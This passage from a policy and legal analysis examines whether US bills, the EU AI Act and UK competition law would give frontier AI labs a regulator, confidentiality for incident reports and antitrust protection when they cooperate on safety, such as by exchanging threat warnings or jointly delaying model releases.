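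Public criticism has mostly concerned Amodei's call for a waiver rather than the text of this bill. Some lawmakers share the worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The bill gives some grounds for that worry. If labs proved that safety was their exclusive purpose, a court could not reject a delay merely because it harmed customers more than the danger justified.

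Congress could keep the quick exemption for warnings and add conditions for delays, such as a maximum length, public notice once the danger has passed, and an official's approval for any extension. Labs could then act quickly in an emergency without deciding for themselves how long the public should wait.

### What became of the two proposals

Congress usually passes a defence policy bill every year, so members often try to attach other measures to it. Reports differ on whether senators succeeded in attaching the AI exemption to the bill for fiscal 2027. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026, in Semafor) has "sought" in its headline, but its first sentence states that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year. Both can be true if an early version of the bill included the exemption, but that would not show that it survived the negotiations.

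The full Senate had not passed any version by then. MeriTalk reported that a 14 July vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 because Democrats objected to the war in Iran and the level of spending.

The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted Latta's amendment. He helped introduce the separate Schiff–Banks bill the next day, which may mean the amendment had failed, but members sometimes introduce a separate bill as a backup.

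Negotiators were still working on the final defence bill on 28 November (Huber, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, 2026). They could include either version of the exemption, write a new one or leave it out. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. If Congress does not pass the exemption before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the Schiff–Banks bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

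## Would the bills to regulate frontier AI supply the missing regulator and confidentiality?

The main bills would probably give frontier AI a regulator but little antitrust protection for safety cooperation between labs. They would let an agency set rules for each lab or test its models, but none appears to let an agency approve agreements between labs. They also don't appear to shield incident reports from lawsuits as firmly as the 2005 hospital law shields safety analyses.

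### What each proposal would create

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with three main jobs:

- Setting minimum standards for the safety frameworks that larger developers must publish and follow.
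- Receiving reports of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model. A developer would have 72 hours to report one.
- Licensing independent verification organisations, which would assess the largest developers' precautions at least every six months.

The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this mainly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding of danger.

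Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, require more incident reporting, and add audits for AI that helps build new models. None of the reported changes concerns antitrust law.

The two sponsors' June discussion draft would have done slightly more for cooperation. It would have extended the 2015 cyber-sharing law, including its antitrust exemption, through fiscal 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have moved CAISI out of NIST to run the new rules, with $100 million a year in funding, according to the research group LawAI. The sponsors later split the draft into smaller bills, and the FRONTIER Act includes neither provision.

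Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 21 July. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at least 21 days before launch. Developers that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Reporting incidents would be voluntary. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) promises better information sharing between the government and developers, which is different from sharing among developers.

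Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under their bill, Commerce would write the rules and the NSA would review models before release, MeriTalk reported. The review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

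The SAFE AI Act is only an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November. The sponsors promise compulsory incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Warner's separate bill with the same short name deals with AI-generated sexual abuse images.

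Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, labs would report major incidents to the Commerce Department, which could stop a model only with a federal judge's order, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm's summary mentions no exemption from antitrust law, although Anthropic's chief executive had called for an antitrust waiver in September.

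| Proposal and status | Agency with power over models | Supervision of cooperation between labs | Confidentiality of incident reports | Antitrust savings clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: introduced, redraft under way | Commerce | None | Restricted access within Commerce, but no express freedom-of-information exemption | None |
| Secure AI Development Act: introduced | NSA, with a risk board at NIST | None announced | Voluntary reports, which could claim Exemption 4 | None announced |
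| American AI Security Act: introduced | Commerce and the NSA | None reported | None reported; the bill centres on reviews before release | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act: outline | Not named in the sponsors' announcement | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Anthropic's bill: private draft | Commerce, through a court | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Summaries often omit savings clauses, so the last column is firm only for the FRONTIER Act.

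### How secret an incident report would be

If a lab lost control of a model and reported it to Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to restrict the report to staff who need it for their work. State attorneys general could also ask to receive such reports, and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

The bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers the outside assessments of the largest developers, but not incident reports. Commerce would have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold incident reports. Even if Commerce withheld a report, a customer suing the lab could demand the lab's own copy, which the lab would have because reporting would be compulsory.

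The bill could reduce confidentiality in one respect. It would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 among the laws this provision targets. California exempts the reports it receives under SB 53 from its public-records law. If federal reports replaced them, labs would lose that exemption without gaining a clear federal one.

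A narrower bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would protect reports better. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, designated developers would have to notify Commerce of incidents within seven days. Commerce could not release the reports to the public, and filing one would not waive a lab's legal protections, so a lab could include its lawyers' analysis without losing privilege over it. But Commerce could still use a report to enforce the law against the lab that filed it, whereas NASA's reporting programme for pilots largely prevents the FAA from using reports against the pilots who file them.

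### Why a safety regulator could leave the antitrust risk unchanged

The NRC can shut down a reactor, but a savings clause leaves nuclear operators exposed to antitrust suits. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause, so implied immunity would remain possible in principle. It would be hard to establish, though, because Commerce would supervise each lab separately and could not approve or reject an agreement between them.

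The four test cases show how much the bill would leave to ordinary antitrust law:

- Threat report. The bill does not tell Commerce to pass one lab's warning to another, and it does not protect labs that warn each other directly.
- Pooled incident record. Commerce would hold every developer's reports, but would have to share only anonymised, combined findings, in an annual report to Congress and the President. The first would be due by 1 January 2028.
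- Common release test. Each verification organisation would propose its own tests, and the Under Secretary would license it only if they were adequate. Two labs that independently hired the same organisation would face the same tests without having agreed to anything. If they agreed to choose the most lenient one, the licence would not protect that agreement.
- Joint delay. The Secretary could order several labs to hold back dangerous models, but any longer wait that they agreed among themselves would have no protection.

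The Under Secretary might be able to protect threat reports by making them compulsory. The bill requires each larger developer's framework to cover its response to incidents, and lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements. A rule could require a lab that finds a jailbreak to warn every developer whose model is vulnerable to it. An antitrust suit over the warning would then conflict with the lab's legal duty, and that kind of conflict supports implied immunity. But the sponsors describe this rule-making power as narrow, so a developer might challenge the rule.

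The American AI Security Act could serve part of the purpose of a joint delay. Its review would make every covered developer wait up to 60 days, so no lab would need a promise from its competitors before giving the government early access.

The FRONTIER Act might also remove an existing way for labs to get antitrust protection for a joint delay. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could read this as barring officials from approving a joint delay under the Defense Production Act because of such a risk.

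### A regulator modelled on FINRA

In July, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with industry input. Lau and colleagues write that the proposed body was patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The administration does not appear to have published a plan.

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. Its predecessor was the dealers' association in *NASD*, the 1975 case in which the Supreme Court found the restrictions on mutual-fund shares immune from antitrust law.

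Congress gave the SEC extensive control over FINRA:

- New rules. FINRA must file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Major rules need the SEC's approval. Some others take effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.
- Existing rules. The SEC can add to them, change them or delete them without FINRA's consent.
- Individual decisions. A firm that FINRA punishes or refuses to admit can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.
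- Competition. FINRA's rules may not burden competition more than the purposes of securities law require.

The SEC's control supports immunity because it lets an official body stop FINRA from misusing its power. Self-regulation alone does not support immunity. The New York Stock Exchange was also a self-regulator, but it lost in *Silver* because the SEC could not review its decision to cut off a Dallas trader's telephone lines. In 1975, Congress gave the SEC power to review such decisions.

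The Constitution may require this supervision too. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. The court thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body could not exercise that power alone.

An AI version would therefore need an act of Congress. An executive order could create an advisory body, but that body would have no stronger claim to immunity than the planners in *National Gerimedical*, whose advice did not protect Blue Cross. The act would have to give an agency such as the Commerce Department the power to approve the private body's rules and hear appeals from its decisions, and require the agency to consider competition.

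With those powers, the body could propose a common release test and Commerce could publish it for comment. A startup might object that the test would cost $20 million to run, and Commerce could require a cheaper version. A lab that failed the test could appeal. If the labs later faced an antitrust suit over the test, they could cite an official decision on its contents.

Commerce would need enough technical staff to question the labs' proposals, because courts also ask whether a regulator uses its powers. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by writing an express antitrust exemption for approved rules. It would have to address confidentiality separately, because SEC-style supervision does not keep incident reports out of lawsuits.

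### Would this entrench the largest labs?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's warning about "moat-digging" applies to a new regulator as well as to an antitrust exemption, because the largest labs could most easily afford the regulator's audits and might help write its rules.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that the duties it imposes increase with a developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

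Suppose a startup trains a model large enough to fall under the bill, and over three years it earns $60 million and spends $800 million on AI. It would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents. It would not need a safety framework or an annual audit until its spending reached $1 billion. The continuing outside assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

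These thresholds largely resolve the objection about cost, but not the one about power. A startup exempt from audits could still lose its computing supplier if the largest labs agreed not to host models that failed their test. A right of appeal to an agency that had to consider competition might help the startup.

Restrictions on particular kinds of model could also favour the leading labs. In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would concentrate power among a few developers. The signatories have commercial interests, and some are among the industry's largest companies, but their argument is still a reason for a regulator to judge a model by its danger rather than by how its developer distributes it.

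### What the Democratic majorities change

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. Trahan will no longer need Republican support to pass a stricter bill in the House if her party stays united.

The new majorities could also bring the regulator and the antitrust exemption together. The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. The House version of the Schiff–Banks bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914* (2026). Congress could therefore pass either bill without the other. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, which could at least examine both. According to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite, some of the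 Democrats due to lead committees have lobbied against such a panel, which could take work away from them.

The election does not change the votes needed to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says these vote requirements make the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain. Like the Schiff–Banks bill, the regulatory bills introduced in 2026 will expire on 3 January if Congress has not passed them.

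The majorities do not settle the antitrust question either, because Democrats disagree about it. Schiff wants an exemption, while Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden, have criticised the idea. If Congress did create a regulator within the Commerce Department, Trump's appointees would run it until January 2029.

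## Do the European Union and the United Kingdom already supply the missing conditions?

The European Union (EU) has a regulator for frontier AI and keeps much of what labs tell it confidential, but it gives them no immunity from competition law. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, so it has no equivalent regulator or confidentiality protection, but a British minister can exempt an agreement between competitors by order. An American exemption would not bind European authorities, so three US labs that jointly delayed their models under one could still owe fines and damages in Europe.

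### The EU's regulator

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

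Unlike CAISI's tests, these powers do not depend on the labs' consent. But the AI Office has few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but the Commission has not named the recipients.

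Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, covers three kinds of disclosure:

- Model reports. A developer sends the AI Office a report on a model's characteristics, risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains.
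- Incident reports. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.
- Cooperation. The chapter recognises the value of sharing evaluation methods, but it does not require a lab to send incident reports to its competitors.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

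Filing a report with the AI Office creates no antitrust risk, but if a lab also warns a competitor, that warning is voluntary and subject to competition law.

### What Article 78 keeps secret

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, the Commission and others who apply the AI Act must respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. This gives the labs more than Exemption 4 does, because officials have a duty to protect the information and not just permission to withhold it. But it helps with only some of the risks that American confidentiality statutes address:

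- Public requests. The AI Office has good grounds to refuse a journalist who asks for a lab's incident report.
- Lawsuits. The duty binds the officials who receive a report. A court can still order the lab to produce its own copy.
- Penalties. The AI Office can use a report to investigate and fine the lab that filed it.
- Competitors. Officials may not pass one lab's trade secrets to another. To act as a trusted intermediary, the AI Office would need the lab's consent or a version of the report that revealed no secrets.

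The final paragraph of *Article 78* also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published the opposite criticism, that the article protects companies too much. A company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, but a regulator may disclose information only if disclosure is "strictly necessary", a term the Act does not define.

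The AI Act can help competition authorities find cases. *Article 74* requires the national authorities that supervise AI products to report every year on anything they discover that may be relevant to competition law. This duty does not cover the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models.

### Why a regulator gives no immunity

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits firms from making agreements that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. It also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. The AI Act is an ordinary regulation, so it cannot override the treaty.

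American courts deciding on implied immunity consider what powers a regulator has and whether it uses them, whereas European courts consider whether the firms had any freedom of choice. The European Court of Justice held in *Commission v Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that the competition rules do not apply if national law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition. The rules still apply if officials only encourage the conduct, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023).

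Two later cases show how narrow this exception is. In *CIF* (2003), Italian law had required match manufacturers to join a consortium that divided production among them. The Court held that a competition authority must set aside such a law. As Pierluigi Congedo explains in the *Yearbook of Antitrust and Regulatory Studies*, the authority can fine firms for conduct that the law merely suggested or made easier, but not for conduct that it required.

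In the second case, Germany's telecoms regulator had approved Deutsche Telekom's prices, but an EU court held the company responsible in 2008 because it could have asked the regulator to approve different ones (Mondaq, 2008). The case concerned a dominant firm's own prices, but the same test applies to agreements. That test is much stricter than the American approach in *Gordon*, where the SEC's scrutiny and approval helped make fixed commissions immune.

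The labs fall far short of this test. Georgetown University's research centre CSET describes the Code as voluntary, so labs that cite it to justify a common release test are relying on encouragement. An order from the Commission to withhold a model would be different, because each lab would then be obeying the law.

If a law required labs to exchange warnings, Article 101 would not cover the required exchange. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD, advises firms under such a requirement to share only what the law requires.

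### Defending an agreement under Article 101(3)

Some agreements restrict competition "by object", which means that their nature makes them harmful enough for an authority to condemn without measuring their effects. This resembles the American per se rule, except that firms can still try to justify the agreement under Article 101(3). They must prove four things:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
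2. Customers receive a fair share of the benefit, enough to make up for the harm.
3. The restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
4. Competition survives for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Safety can count here if it makes the product better for customers. That gives the labs more room to rely on safety than *Professional Engineers* does, but they would still need evidence that customers gain at least as much as they lose. According to the European Union's note, restrictions by object generally fail at least two of the conditions.

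The four test cases would fare differently:

- Threat report. A one-way disclosure can break EU law. A lab that receives commercially sensitive information and stays in the market is presumed to use it, unless it publicly distances itself or reports the disclosure to the authorities. But technical issues relevant to the whole industry are generally not commercially sensitive, so a jailbreak warning without launch plans should be fairly safe.
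- Pooled incident record. In a market with very few firms, even combined figures may help them coordinate. A pool can also harm firms left outside it. The Commission raised that concern about Insurance Ireland's claims database, whose participants held 98% of the market and used it to detect fraud. Labs that excluded startups from an incident record could face the same objection.
- Common release test. The guidelines are favourable to standards that anyone can help write and nobody has to follow. A test that every lab promises to apply would need a fuller defence.
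- Joint delay. An exchange about future product characteristics can restrict competition by object, and an agreement to hold products back is more serious still.

The Commission's *Car Emissions* decision of July 2021 is a warning about the last two. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had developed systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. The Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required, and it fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Labs that agreed on a maximum amount of safety testing could face the same charge, so in Europe too a common release test should set only a minimum.

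The labs have some useful precedents for sharing information. For example, the European Union's note lists the benefits of online marketplaces warning each other about sellers of counterfeit goods. Labs could argue that comparing signs of a distillation campaign is much the same.

### Asking the Commission first

Labs can ask the European Commission for a guidance letter under its *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022). The question must be new, and the Commission must think an answer would be useful, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022). Questions about cooperation on frontier AI safety would probably qualify as new.

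A letter does not bind courts, so customers could still sue. Bird & Bird's *EU* notes that nobody used the earlier version of the procedure in about 20 years. The Commission has since issued letters under the new notice, including one in July 2025 to port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together.

The Commission has moved faster in an emergency. CDE Almería's *Commission adopts a more flexible antitrust informal guidance notice* describes a temporary framework for assessing urgent cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the Commission adopted in April 2020 and withdrew in 2022. Under that framework, the Commission sent a comfort letter to makers of generic medicines that wanted to coordinate to prevent shortages in hospitals. Like the American agreements under the Defense Production Act, that cooperation aimed to increase supply, so it is a poor precedent for a joint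 delay.

EU law also lets the Commission formally declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the public interest requires it. The Commission would first have to conclude that the agreement did not restrict competition or that it met the four conditions. National authorities and courts could not contradict the decision, but the Commission appears never to have used this power.

### The United Kingdom's exclusion orders

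Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, the British equivalent of Article 101, prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the UK. A separate section allows a defence much like Article 101(3). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the prohibition.

No British law gives a regulator power over frontier models or protects labs' incident reports, and the AI Security Institute depends on the labs' consent.

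But the Act gives the Secretary of State, a government minister, a power that no American official has. Under Schedule 3, the minister can exclude an agreement, or a category of agreements, from Chapter I if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Chapter I then no longer applies to the agreement, so neither the CMA nor private claimants can use it against the firms. The minister can attach conditions and can backdate the order to cover an agreement that firms have already made.

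The government used this power in March 2020, when panic buying emptied supermarket shelves. An order let grocers share information about stock levels and coordinate matters such as opening hours, deliveries and staff. It did not let them share costs or prices. Firms had to notify the minister of their agreements within 14 days, and the government published a register of those agreements.

A similar order could cover all four kinds of AI safety cooperation. An order for a pooled incident record could exclude prices and launch dates and require the labs to tell the minister who took part. An order for a joint delay could set a maximum length. The minister would have to explain why the danger was exceptional and compelling, which would be easier after a serious attack than after a worrying test result. The order would protect the labs only under British competition law.

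### A joint delay under an American exemption

Suppose Congress passes the Schiff–Banks bill, and three American labs then discover that their next models can help a novice make a biological weapon. They notify the Justice Department and agree to delay releasing the models for three months everywhere, including Europe. If the labs prove their purpose, American customers cannot recover damages.

The leading case on whether European law would still apply is the European Court of Justice's *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), known as *Wood Pulp*. The European Commission had fined pulp producers from the United States, Canada and Finland for coordinating the prices they charged European customers. Some of the Americans belonged to an export association that the Webb-Pomerene Act exempted from US antitrust law.

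The Court held that the law applies where firms carry out an agreement, even if they made it elsewhere, because firms could otherwise avoid the law by meeting abroad. The producers sold directly to European buyers at coordinated prices, so the law applied to them whether or not they had offices in Europe. The American exemption did not protect them, because the Webb-Pomerene Act allowed export cartels but did not require them. The producers could therefore have obeyed both laws by not coordinating their prices.

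The Schiff–Banks bill would also permit cooperation without requiring it, so the same reasoning would apply. The labs would have a weak defence if they argued that they had carried out nothing in Europe because they had sold nothing new there. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the Court accepted that EU law also reaches conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Intel's conduct included paying the computer maker Lenovo to delay laptops with a competitor's chips.

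| Who could act | Under which law | What they could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission or a national competition authority | Article 101 | An order to end the agreement, and fines of up to 10% of each lab's worldwide turnover |
| Customers in the EU | Article 101, in national courts | Their actual loss plus interest |
| The CMA | Chapter I | An order to end the agreement, and fines of up to 10% of each lab's worldwide turnover |
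| Customers in the UK | Chapter I | Their actual loss plus interest, possibly through a collective action that covers everyone who does not opt out |

If European businesses proved that the delay cost them €40 million, the labs would owe them about that sum, not three times as much. Fines could be far larger, up to €2 billion for a lab with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, although the Commission might choose not to act against a short delay with a convincing reason.

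The Commission could easily prove the agreement, because the three labs would have described their restriction in writing to the Justice Department. The bill would keep that notice from the American public, but the Commission could demand the labs' own documents. By contrast, the Court annulled most of the findings against the pulp producers in 1993 because coordination was not the only plausible explanation for their similar prices.

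The labs could still defend themselves under Article 101(3) and its British equivalent. They would have to show that customers gained from the delay and that nothing less restrictive, such as a test that stopped only dangerous models, would have worked. The bill would not require them to prove either point in the United States.

An order from the Commerce Department to wait would put the labs in a stronger position than the exemption, because the Court of Justice left open in *Wood Pulp* whether the EU would have to refrain from applying its competition law if another country's law required the conduct rather than merely exempting it.

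To jointly delay releasing their models worldwide, the labs would therefore need a British exclusion order, a European Commission decision and the American exemption. They could avoid the European claims by releasing the models in Europe on time, but then anyone there could use them to help make a biological weapon.
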